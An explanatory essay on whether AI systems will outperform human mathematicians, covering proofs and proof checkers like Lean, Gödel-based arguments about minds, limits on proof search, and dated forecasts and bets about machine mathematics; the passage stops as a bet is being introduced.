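# Will Computers Outperform Humans at Research Mathematics, and How Would Machine Mathematics Differ?

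## What mathematicians do, and what outperforming them could mean

Research mathematics is the work of finding out which mathematical statements are true, and why. People have done it since antiquity, and since the 1950s some have forecast that computers would one day do it better. For decades nobody could seriously test those forecasts. In 2026, AI systems settled many questions that human specialists had failed to answer, including a few that had been open for more than a century. Whether AI systems now outperform mathematicians depends partly on what mathematicians do, which is less obvious than it looks from outside.

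### Conjectures, theorems and proofs

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. A proof derives a statement step by step from established results, which ultimately rest on a short list of basic assumptions called axioms. A conjecture becomes a theorem once someone proves it. A single counterexample, an object for which a general claim fails, disproves the claim. If nobody has found a proof or a counterexample, the question is an open problem.

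Around 300 BC, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them all together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so some prime is missing from the list. Therefore no finite list contains every prime.

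The new number is sometimes prime, as in 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and this one counterexample disproves the claim that the new number is always prime. Euclid's proof still holds, because 59 and 509 were not on the list.

Conjectures often start with someone studying data. In the late 1700s Legendre and the young Gauss each studied tables of primes and guessed, in slightly different forms, that the number of primes below a large number N is roughly N divided by its natural logarithm. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved this about a century later, in 1896. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026) explains that the proof took so long because it needed complex analysis, the calculus of numbers that involve the square root of −1, which did not yet exist when Gauss made his guess. Different people made the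 guess, built the theory and found the proof.

### How mathematicians accept a proof

Most proofs are informal. The author writes in ordinary mathematical language and leaves out routine steps that a trained reader can supply. A journal then asks other specialists, called referees, to check the argument before publishing it.

Papers in some fields now routinely run past a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao (2026) report in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that referees do not always check line by line unless the result is famous. Experienced readers rely on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of an argument: whether it has a clear strategy, where the hard part lies, and how the author got past it. The geometer William Thurston described much the same thing in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Thurston wrote that experts believed Andrew Wiles's proof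 of Fermat's Last Theorem on the strength of its main ideas, long before anybody could check the details. He thought this social process worked well on the whole, since people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at sensing a weak point. It does let errors through, and Yang-Hui He points out that some papers in the very best journals are wrong.

Mathematicians developed the smell test by reading human authors, whose bad proofs usually look bad. A language model can write a polished argument that contains a gross mistake, or an ugly one that is correct, so the test is less reliable than it used to be.

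In a formal proof, a person or program writes out every definition and step in a programming language, and a proof checker accepts the result only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use a checker called Lean. Writing one can take a lot of work. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, gives the example of the school identity (x + y)³ = x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² + y³. Proving it from the axioms takes many separate applications of the rules for reordering and rebracketing, although helper programs called tactics can fill in such steps. Early in 2026, Klowden and Tao still estimated that formalization, the translation of an informal proof into a formal one, took five to ten times as much effort as writing the informal proof. AI systems have since taken over much of that work.

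Formalizing a proof gives a mathematician certainty about its steps. *Annals of Mathematics* would publish Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal balls, only with a disclaimer that its referees were not fully certain of it. Hales put together a team that formalized the whole argument, and the disclaimer is now gone. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks each proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

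### Rule-bound provers and language models

Checking a proof is one job for a computer. Finding one, which computer scientists call proof search, is another and much harder.

Programs have tried to prove theorems since 1956, when Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theory Machine proved some early theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In these older programs, people supply the axioms, the rules of inference and a strategy for combining them, and the program works through combinations until it reaches the target. Trying every possible proof would eventually find one if one existed, but it would usually be hopelessly slow, as Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Better strategies have worked on some problems. In 1996 William McCune used such a program to prove the Robbins conjecture,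 a question from the 1930s about whether a short set of axioms captures the algebra of logic. People could read that proof, and within a year somebody had simplified it. But the machine proof of a 2012 theorem, found with a program called Waldmeister, fills more than 1,000 pages. Buzzard describes the proofs these programs find as "low-level", meaning long chains of small moves inside a simple theory.

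A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values and no built-in rules of logic. Its makers set the values by training it on an enormous quantity of text until it can estimate which word or symbol is likely to come next in any passage. It writes by repeating this step. The early results in mathematics were plausible but unreliable. Buzzard reported in 2023 that ChatGPT could recite Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, but failed when asked to prove that infinitely many primes end in the digit 7. It adapted Euclid's argument by multiplying together a list of such primes, multiplying by 10 and adding 7, then wrote that the result must have a new prime factor ending in 7. But a list containing only 17 gives 177, which is 3 × 59, and neither factor ends in 7. Infinitely many primes do end in 7, but this argument, which an undergraduate might also make,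 does not prove it.

A second kind of training, reinforcement learning, changed this. The model makes many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's values so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. In mathematics a proof checker can do the scoring, and its verdict doesn't depend on how persuasively a proof is written. Google DeepMind built its AlphaProof system around Lean for this reason. Buzzard had worried that half a proof has no obvious score and that there are infinitely many possible next moves at every point in a proof. Progress on both problems came from training a model to judge which moves look promising, rather than from improving the hand-written strategies used before.

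Yang-Hui He lists other differences between the systems of 2026 and the chatbots of three years earlier. The newer systems hand calculations to other software and use far more computing on each question, in effect thinking for longer. They also run as AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps on their own with tools such as a proof checker. Agents often work in groups, where one writes a proof and another looks for flaws in it. A model used this way can be wrong most of the time and still produce a correct theorem, provided the checking catches the failures.

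### Four meanings of "outperform"

The simplest way for a machine to outperform mathematicians is to prove or refute a conjecture that people have failed to settle. Buzzard defined superhuman mathematics in roughly this way in 2024, while calling the idea "science fiction". This definition doesn't specify how much help the machine can have. In the strictest version, no human supplies mathematical ideas once the problem is stated, but people also count results that came out of long conversations between a mathematician and a model.

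Speed and cost are separate measures of performance. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who worked with DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that each result the team got from an AI system in a day or two might have taken an expert a few months. Fast results are not always cheap. OpenAI said the computing for ten results it published on 1 August 2026 cost about $2,000, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a summary of the announcement by a company called noze. A month later, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each, took as many as 10,000 agents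 and, Klainerman reports, many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Such figures also tend to leave out failed attempts, and Etingof and Gerovitch caution that a list of successes does not show how many there were.

Mathematicians also choose questions and build theories. Klainerman illustrates this with the quintic. Schoolchildren learn a formula for solving quadratic equations, and mathematicians long sought one for equations of degree five. Abel proved that no general formula of that type exists. Galois then explained why, by relating the solvability of an equation to the symmetries among its solutions. His idea transformed algebra, while hardly anyone now remembers Abel's original proof. A machine could be superb at finding proofs like Abel's without ever producing an idea like Galois's. *Principia*-style rules would never have produced such an idea, and it is an open question whether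 rewarding machines for finished proofs will.

Yang-Hui He and colleagues have tried to make this testable with their half-joking Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, a machine must produce a conjecture without human steering, and the conjecture must be one that people can state precisely and that is hard and interesting enough for the community to work on. In late 2026, He judged that no major conjecture had passed. Two came close. One was an unexpected pattern in elliptic curves, a much-studied family of equations, that looks like a flock of starlings when plotted. It failed because people had steered the search. The other, a relation between properties of knots, failed because the team that found it also proved it. The requirement that a conjecture give the community something to work on will seem odder as machines improve, since a system that conjectured something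 deep and quickly proved it would also fail.

Finally, mathematicians help one another understand mathematics, and many of them regard this as the point of the field. Thurston compared answers without understanding to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people discover they didn't want. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, agrees, and finds current models much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. There is disagreement about how much understanding should count. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) takes the extreme position that even a perfectly sound AI proof has value only insofar as it contributes to the shared activity of mathematicians. But Etingof and Gerovitch count tools for applications among the functions of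 mathematics, and an engineer can use a true formula without knowing why it holds. Cohn would reply that people outside mathematics seldom know which question to ask, so answers without understanding usually address the wrong question. That seems right for new applications, but less so for a formula already in use.

People, like machines, can be much better at one of these abilities than at another. Early in his career Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising students to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Plenty of good problems remained, but Thurston thought that his papers were too hard to learn from and that newcomers saw little chance of understanding the subject or getting credit for their work. The subject declined for years, even though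 he had outperformed everyone at proving theorems in it.

Forecasts about machines often do not specify which ability they concern. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy did specify one in 2020, when he extrapolated from chess and Go that computers would surpass humans at proving theorems by 2030. In July 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and he included new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman objects that such predictions mistake theorem-proving for the purpose of mathematics. That would be a fair objection to Szegedy's forecast, which covers only theorem-proving. Tsimerman's forecast is broader, so the dispute there is about whether machines will also be able to produce good conjectures and definitions.

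### The position in December 2026

Machines now prove or refute stated conjectures that the best human specialists could not, and often do so quickly. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts hundreds of long-standing open problems solved with AI since September, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. People still posed nearly all of the questions. Mathematicians do not yet know whether the machines have built new theories or combined existing ones with unusual persistence, and the machines explain mathematics much less well than a good human author does.

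The evidence on how far computers can go in mathematics is of very mixed quality. Logicians and computer scientists have argued from first principles about what a machine could ever prove. Individuals have published dated predictions since 1958, some backed by bets, and researchers have polled experts. Competition problems and purpose-built tests measure performance under controlled conditions, while the list of open problems solved shows performance outside them. The evidence on how machine mathematics differs from human mathematics comes from the histories of proofs too long to read, the experience of people who run proof checkers, a few direct measurements of AI proofs against human ones, the subjects of the theorems, and mathematicians' reports of how their work is changing.

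## Theoretical arguments: is there a limit, and why might machines get there early?

Before anyone had built an electronic computer, logicians proved that there are things no computer can do. People have since used those results to argue that machines will never match mathematicians, or that open problems will stay hard for everyone to settle. Others have argued that mathematics should be one of the first subjects in which machines overtake people, because a program can check a proof. Several of these arguments had implications that could be tested in 2026.

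### Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds are not machines

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference that somebody could apply mechanically. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system containing a moderate amount of arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. He coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that claims about proofs became claims about numbers, and then built a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove, by a routine calculation, that a proof of G exists. That is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

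In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds, which Jason Megill explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. A machine that proves theorems of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so its output matches that of some formal system, and there is a sentence G that it cannot prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so Lucas concluded that the person is not that machine. Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence. Lucas claimed only that a mind can outdo any given machine in this one respect, but he thought this was enough to show that minds and machines differ.

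Many logicians think the argument fails, and Raatikainen names Putnam, Boolos, Davis, Feferman and Shapiro among them. The usual reply is that Gödel proved only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. Asserting G outright requires knowing that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a person's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to some formal system, the person is in the same position. Nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system, since in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, including G.

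Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are mistakes that they correct once they notice them, and that anyone whose reasoning was fundamentally inconsistent would end up believing anything. This makes fundamental inconsistency seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Lucas later mentioned that a contradiction might be so deep in someone's beliefs that they never use it.

The physicist Roger Penrose offered a different version in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F together with the assumption "I am F" is sound too. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. But the larger system can't prove that sentence, even though it is supposed to capture all my reasoning. Penrose concluded that no such F exists. The philosopher David Chalmers thought the weakest step was "I know that my reasoning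 is sound", and argued that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself. Penrose replied that only "unassailable" beliefs count, not ordinary slips. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found that word too vague. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error only in 1890. It is hard to see how a mathematician in 1885 could have known that the proof was not unassailable.

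Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that nobody could ever solve. Lucas thought that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but Koellner stresses that Gödel did not argue that his incompleteness theorems alone rule out a mechanical mind. Alan Turing had already pointed out in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950) that limits on machines do not prove human superiority.

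Even if the argument succeeded, it would matter little to research mathematics. Mathematicians studying primes or fluids nearly always look for proofs from standard axioms, which a machine can also use. A language model isn't tied to one formal system either. Like a person, it can propose a new axiom, and it can be wrong. In 2018 the mathematician Chris Budd still cited Gödel's theorem, along with a lack of creativity, when discussing in *Will machine learning replace mathematicians?* why computers could not do deep mathematics. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, but it shows that the theorem was not what had been holding computers back.

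### No method settles every question

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann described the main problem of mathematical logic as finding a mechanical procedure that would decide, for any statement of formal logic, whether it is valid. A year later G. H. Hardy was relieved that nobody had one, because with such a procedure "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure can exist.

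Turing's argument starts from a simpler question, whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose some program H could always answer this. Then we could build a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when fed its own text, and does the opposite. When fed its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. A program that could decide which statements have proofs cannot exist either, because it would give us H. We could use it to check whether "this program stops" has a proof. If the program stops, the record of its run proves that it stops, and if it doesn't, a sound system has no proof that it stops.

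Trying every possible proof in turn still works if the statement has a proof or a disproof. If it has neither, the search runs forever, and someone watching can't tell whether it is about to succeed.

Restricting the subject does not necessarily help. Presburger arithmetic deals with whole numbers and addition but not multiplication, and Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that decides every statement in it. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such procedure must sometimes take more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on a statement of n symbols, where c is a fixed constant. If c were 1, the bound would be about 4 billion steps at n = 5 and a 309-digit number at n = 10. Rabin suggested that the poor performance of theorem-proving programs was inherent in the task.

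Suppose we only want short proofs. A program can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every candidate. Each candidate is quick to check, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with n. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers notes on the website of a theorem-proving project that the short-proof problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method finds short proofs quickly in every case.

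These results don't show whether people or machines are better at mathematics. People could escape Church and Turing's theorem only if they could do something that no program can, which Lucas failed to establish. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially whoever does the searching, and a brain works through them far more slowly than a computer. The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that open questions will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason that they are hard for people. They argue that running many processors at once doesn't change this, since any machine we build has a fixed number of processors while the number of candidates keeps growing.

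Dean and Naibo also drew a stronger conclusion, that AI would not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions. They acknowledged that the main gap in this argument is that the theorems concern all statements, while those mathematicians choose to study might be much easier than the worst cases. They wrote that it would be highly relevant if automated methods had settled a long-standing open question or were about to, but in 2024 they knew of no high-profile example. The successes they examined used brute-force search, and nearly all came down to showing that some finite object exists, which a long enough search will confirm if it does.

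The Riemann hypothesis doesn't have that form, because it is a claim about infinitely many numbers, and checking cases could refute it but never prove it. The November 2026 proof therefore counts against the stronger conclusion, as do the many older problems that AI systems have settled. Church and Turing's theorem and the worst-case results still stand, but they turned out to be a poor guide to the problems mathematicians actually pose.

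### How people avoid the search

People found long and complicated proofs well before computers could, so the statements they work on must have some property that makes them tractable. Gowers has made it a research project to find out what it is. *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022) summarises the plan. Mathematicians work on only a small part of the space of all statements, those that are natural, beautiful or useful to some larger programme, and they look for proofs that explain something. Gowers wanted to know what distinguishes this part, why people can find proofs in it, and how to program a computer to find them in the same way.

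In *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm* (2022), Gowers treats finding a proof as finding a path through a network of positions, where each position is a problem. A move from one position to another might replace a word by its definition, apply a known theorem, or put off a choice until later. Each move replaces the statement to be proved with another that would imply it, and the proof is complete when what remains is trivially true.

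One of Gowers's examples is the proof that the union of two closed sets is closed. A set is closed if every point outside it has a ball around it that misses the set. For a point outside both sets, one ball around it, of radius α, misses the first set, and another, of radius β, misses the second. The proof needs a single ball, of radius δ, that misses both. The program leaves δ blank and carries on until the only remaining requirement is that δ be no bigger than α and no bigger than β, which the smaller of the two satisfies. A program that tried out values of δ from the start would have infinitely many to choose from.

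Such habits can greatly shorten the search for a proof. If a proof takes 20 steps, with 50 possible moves at each, there are 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, paths. A computer checking a billion paths a second would need more than 20 million times the age of the universe to try them all. If good judgement cuts the choice to 3 moves per step, only 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, paths remain, and the same computer can check them in under four seconds.

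Longer proofs also require judgement about what to prove along the way. With 40 steps and only 3 choices at each, there are about 10¹⁹ paths, which would take nearly 400 years to search. But if someone spots a statement halfway along that is worth proving for its own sake, the problem splits into two searches of 3.5 billion paths each. Much of a mathematician's skill is in spotting such statements.

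Until recently, researchers were divided over how to get a computer to find proofs. Gowers distinguishes a human-oriented approach, which copies the way people find proofs, from a machine-oriented one, which exploits a computer's speed and memory. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) wrote a human-oriented program whose proofs read like a person's, and they argued that this was possible only because it followed human thinking closely. In a lecture, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers argued that the field had reached an impasse and would have to return to the human-oriented approach to get past it. The project he announced in 2022 used explicit rules and as few black boxes as possible, though he expected that some of the work might need the kind of pattern recognition machine learning does better.

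Azerbayev admired the questions but doubted that the answers would produce a strong theorem prover. Programmers had tried writing down the rules for vision, speech and board games, but each new rule exposed more exceptions. Learning from examples worked far better. Azerbayev's explanation is that some skills depend on procedures too complicated for anyone to write down. Playing Go seems to be one of them, and Azerbayev thought that proving theorems probably was too, but did not rule out that it might be simpler than Go. Teaching provides further evidence, because if we could state the rules for finding proofs, teachers would presumably have worked them out, but students still learn mainly by solving a lot of exercises.

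Azerbayev was right about which approach would succeed first, as the breakthroughs of 2026 came from learned systems. One was a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI, quoted in Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, attributed it to a general-purpose reasoning model rather than a system built for mathematics. In a talk at a later Cambridge meeting, *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?*, Gowers still defended studying how people find proofs, but "more tentatively". Gowers's first two questions remain largely unanswered. Azerbayev had thought they were worth pursuing anyway, and compared a strong prover without a theory of mathematics to a language model without a theory of meaning.

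### Do the machines prune?

It is less clear whether the learned systems prune as people do or rely on speed. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, Gowers guessed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the models relied largely on wide knowledge and the ability to try many unlikely ideas. Gowers calls a mathematician's sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere "nose", and did not think the models had quite acquired it. In conversation, ChatGPT would report that it had reduced a problem to a much narrower question. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without any visible progress.

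Gowers gave two reasons why more training might not fix this. Published proofs leave out dead ends, so a model trained on them sees few examples of bad directions. And a system that can explore many paths has less need to be selective than a slow human. He suggested penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends and for taking answers from the literature. But he thought models would probably learn to recognise promising directions fairly soon, perhaps without any such change.

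A count of failed attempts would help to settle this, but companies seldom publish one. Willison (2026) put the cost of OpenAI's August results at under $2,000 for each of the ten problems, and noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The arithmetic of search gives some indirect evidence. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took up to 10,000 agents, but extra agents alone can't explain a long proof. Exploring 10,000 times as many paths extends the search by only two steps if there are 50 choices at each step, and by eight if there are 3. The models must already discard most of the bad moves, even if they do it less thoroughly than a good mathematician. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) similarly describes the AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed,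 as apparently a mixture of learned intuition and extensive search.

When people prune a search, they sometimes discard the right branch. A commenter quoted by Logic Matters suggested that mathematicians may have missed the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture partly because they believed the conjecture. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, quoted in Nature, compared another AI result to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". A searcher with slightly worse judgment and much more time will find things that a more selective one rejects.

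### Why mathematics might come early

Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of scored practice. A Go program can play against itself as often as its makers can afford, and the rules determine who won. Proof checkers allow the same sort of unlimited practice in mathematics. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora made this comparison in a 2025 lecture, which Harris reported in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, and said the Go program beat people because it was "basically tireless". Christian Szegedy's forecast, which extrapolated from chess and Go, relies on the same similarity. The similarity also helps to explain why companies have put so much money into mathematics. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Quanta Magazine that they see combining the insights of machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

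The comparison with Go is imperfect. A Go program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so it wins some games, loses others, and learns from both. In mathematics, a problem can be so hard that every attempt fails, which leaves no success for training to reinforce. A program learning mathematics therefore needs a supply of problems just beyond its current ability.

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton (2025), who works on the theory of AI alignment, thought that AI could become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years while still doing most office jobs worse than people. By "vastly superhuman" Hilton meant able to take any problem that a human mathematician might have solved in ten years and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. A fixed collection of human proofs could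 not train such a system, because training requires a way to check solutions that people could not have produced. Hilton thought two additions would be enough, given sufficient scale. The first was automatically generated problems, varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and finely graded in difficulty. The second was reliable translation from ordinary mathematical language into formal proofs, so that models could not earn rewards with plausible but invalid arguments.

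Most office work lacks this kind of marking. It may take months or years to learn whether someone has run a small business well, and gathering such feedback is expensive. Hilton also extrapolated from revenue. AI companies earned roughly 0.01% of world GDP in 2025, and even if OpenAI's optimistic growth projections held for eight years, the share would reach only about 1% by 2033.

Readers of the post questioned both halves of this argument. One thought that formal proofs might be unnecessary, since AI could learn to check informal ones, as mathematicians always have. If so, that skill might carry over to software and other work, giving mathematics less of a head start. Hilton agreed that this was possible in principle but thought that machine learning was less robust than people, and that checking against known answers would stop working once models passed human ability. The same reader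 pointed out that Hilton had set aside the effect of AI on AI research. Systems that were superhuman at every easily checked task could speed up that research, and broad automation might then follow quickly.

The part about mathematics has held up well. Within about a year of the post, AI systems had settled problems that specialists had failed to solve for much longer than ten years. They have not met Hilton's full definition, which requires answering every problem of that difficulty within hours. The comparison with other work can't be judged yet, because the forecast runs to 2033. The successes also don't show that formal checking was essential. OpenAI's description of its model fits the broad argument about rewards, since a general-purpose model may have practised on a great many mathematical questions with checkable answers, but it doesn't fit the idea that a specialised formal prover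 had to come first.

One objection is that there is too little mathematics to learn from, but models can create more data by practising, since every attempt that passes a checker is a new correct proof. Failed attempts are also useful because they contain the dead ends that Gowers found missing from published papers. Gowers also observed that people learn to do research more by doing it than by imitating finished proofs. Hilton allowed that progress might slow for a while once models had learned what they could from human work, though he would not have bet on it, and no such slowdown occurred in 2026.

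The harder objection is that a proof checker can verify a proof but can't judge whether the theorem was worth proving. Another reader of Hilton's post said mathematicians had told them that the bottleneck is deciding what to prove. Arora looked forward to AI systems that pose their own questions, but a machine can generate endless true statements that nobody would care about, and the checker will accept them all. Hilton agreed that a purely formal system would struggle to capture mathematicians' sense of what is interesting, which is why his scheme starts from problems in ordinary language. A model trained on human writing picks up some of this taste. One could also reward a new definition or conjecture for shortening the proofs of other theorems, which a computer can measure. That would capture part of what made Galois's idea valuable, but only for theorems that somebody already wanted to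 prove, and some of the best ideas became useful long after people had them. Machines' ability to choose questions has not yet had a real test, because in 2026 people still supplied nearly all of them.

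## Predictions and bets by individuals since 1958

Hilton's 2025 forecast included an argument and a deadline. People have been predicting when computers would reach goals in mathematics since 1958. Some also named a theorem or bet money, which makes their forecasts easier to check.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write the Logic Theory Machine, made four forecasts for the next ten years. One was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and another was that a computer would be world chess champion. Their own program, which had found its proofs by following rules of thumb, much as a student might, gave them grounds for optimism, and they expected such programs to improve quickly. An essay in Boston Review quotes their larger vision of a world in which machines exceed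 human "intellectual power and speed".

No computer had discovered and proved an important new theorem by 1968, the deadline Simon and Newell set in 1958. When one first did depends on what counts as "discover" and "important". In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computing to prove that four colours suffice for any map, but they devised the argument themselves and the computer worked through the cases. McCune's program found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996, though the question mattered mainly to specialists. The clearest early case may be the AI counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who called the problem "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. By that standard Simon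 and Newell's theorem forecast was 58 years late. Their chess forecast was 29 years late, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### Gowers's shrinking century

Timothy Gowers's 2000 essay *Rough structure and classification* asked whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. Gowers expected computers to overtake people at mathematics within the century, in three stages. At first they would help with routine work, like a well-read but slightly obtuse colleague. In a conversation Gowers invented to illustrate this, a mathematician asks whether every sufficiently large and dense set of whole numbers contains three of the form a, a + d and a + d², and the computer answers yes, because d can be zero. In the next stage computers would find more of the proofs while people still chose the direction. In the last they would be better than people, and mathematicians would be left learning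 how to use them.

*The future of proof* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2015) reports a 2015 panel discussion in which Gowers still saw a good chance that human mathematicians would have made themselves obsolete by the end of the century. He argued that an experienced teacher can almost write down how a diligent but not especially bright student finds a proof, and that if the method can be written down, a computer can carry it out. He added that computers good enough to prove results would also become good at deciding which results to prove.

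Two years later, Gowers (2017) predicted a much shorter timeline in *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, writing that computers would "probably surpass humans at finding proofs within a small number of decades".

The forecast of 2000 gave only a latest date, so the events of 2026 don't contradict it, but it would have badly misled a student who planned a career around it. The 2017 forecast was closer, although the events of 2026 came nine years after it, which is less than one decade. Gowers was right that machines would become good at finding proofs, but wrong that they would get there by a human-oriented route. His claim about choosing questions has not yet been tested.

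### Ten years for Szegedy, and ten for Buzzard

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, was the boldest forecaster of the next few years. Kevin Buzzard reported Szegedy's ten-year forecast for theorem-proving in 2020. According to the Boston Review essay, Szegedy made it in 2019, for 2029.

The essay parodies extrapolation from games as a syllogism: people said a computer would never master Go, a computer did, Go is a game, mathematics is a game, so AI will "solve" mathematics. The argument is invalid because no premise states that what is true of one game is true of all games. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks the conclusion is certain, but forecasts are rarely deductions. Szegedy's forecast only required mathematics to resemble Go in the ways that matter for training a program, and it did. For stated conjectures, the forecast came true about three years early.

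Buzzard was more cautious, guessing that no machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis at the press of a button within ten years. Buzzard (2020), in *When will computers prove theorems?*, expected computers to first become tools for finding and checking lemmas, the small results that go into a larger proof. "One day", long afterwards, a computer would announce a proof of a conjecture people cared about, perhaps without being able to explain it. He thought computers would need an extraordinary breakthrough in machine learning even to start reading papers written by people.

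He was right about the order, but the stages came only a few years apart. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

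Buzzard's guess has technically survived so far, because nobody simply pressed a button. In Alpöge's account, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge thought of combining two very different ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the right setting for the real one. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Buzzard's deadline is more than three years away, and it would be rash to bet that machines will still need human guidance for a problem of this size by then.

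### Bets

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both AI safety researchers, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though both had thought it unlikely.

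The most closely documented bet about research mathematics began in March 2025, when Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, started a social media thread making fun of exaggerated claims about AI. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, replied and proposed a bet.

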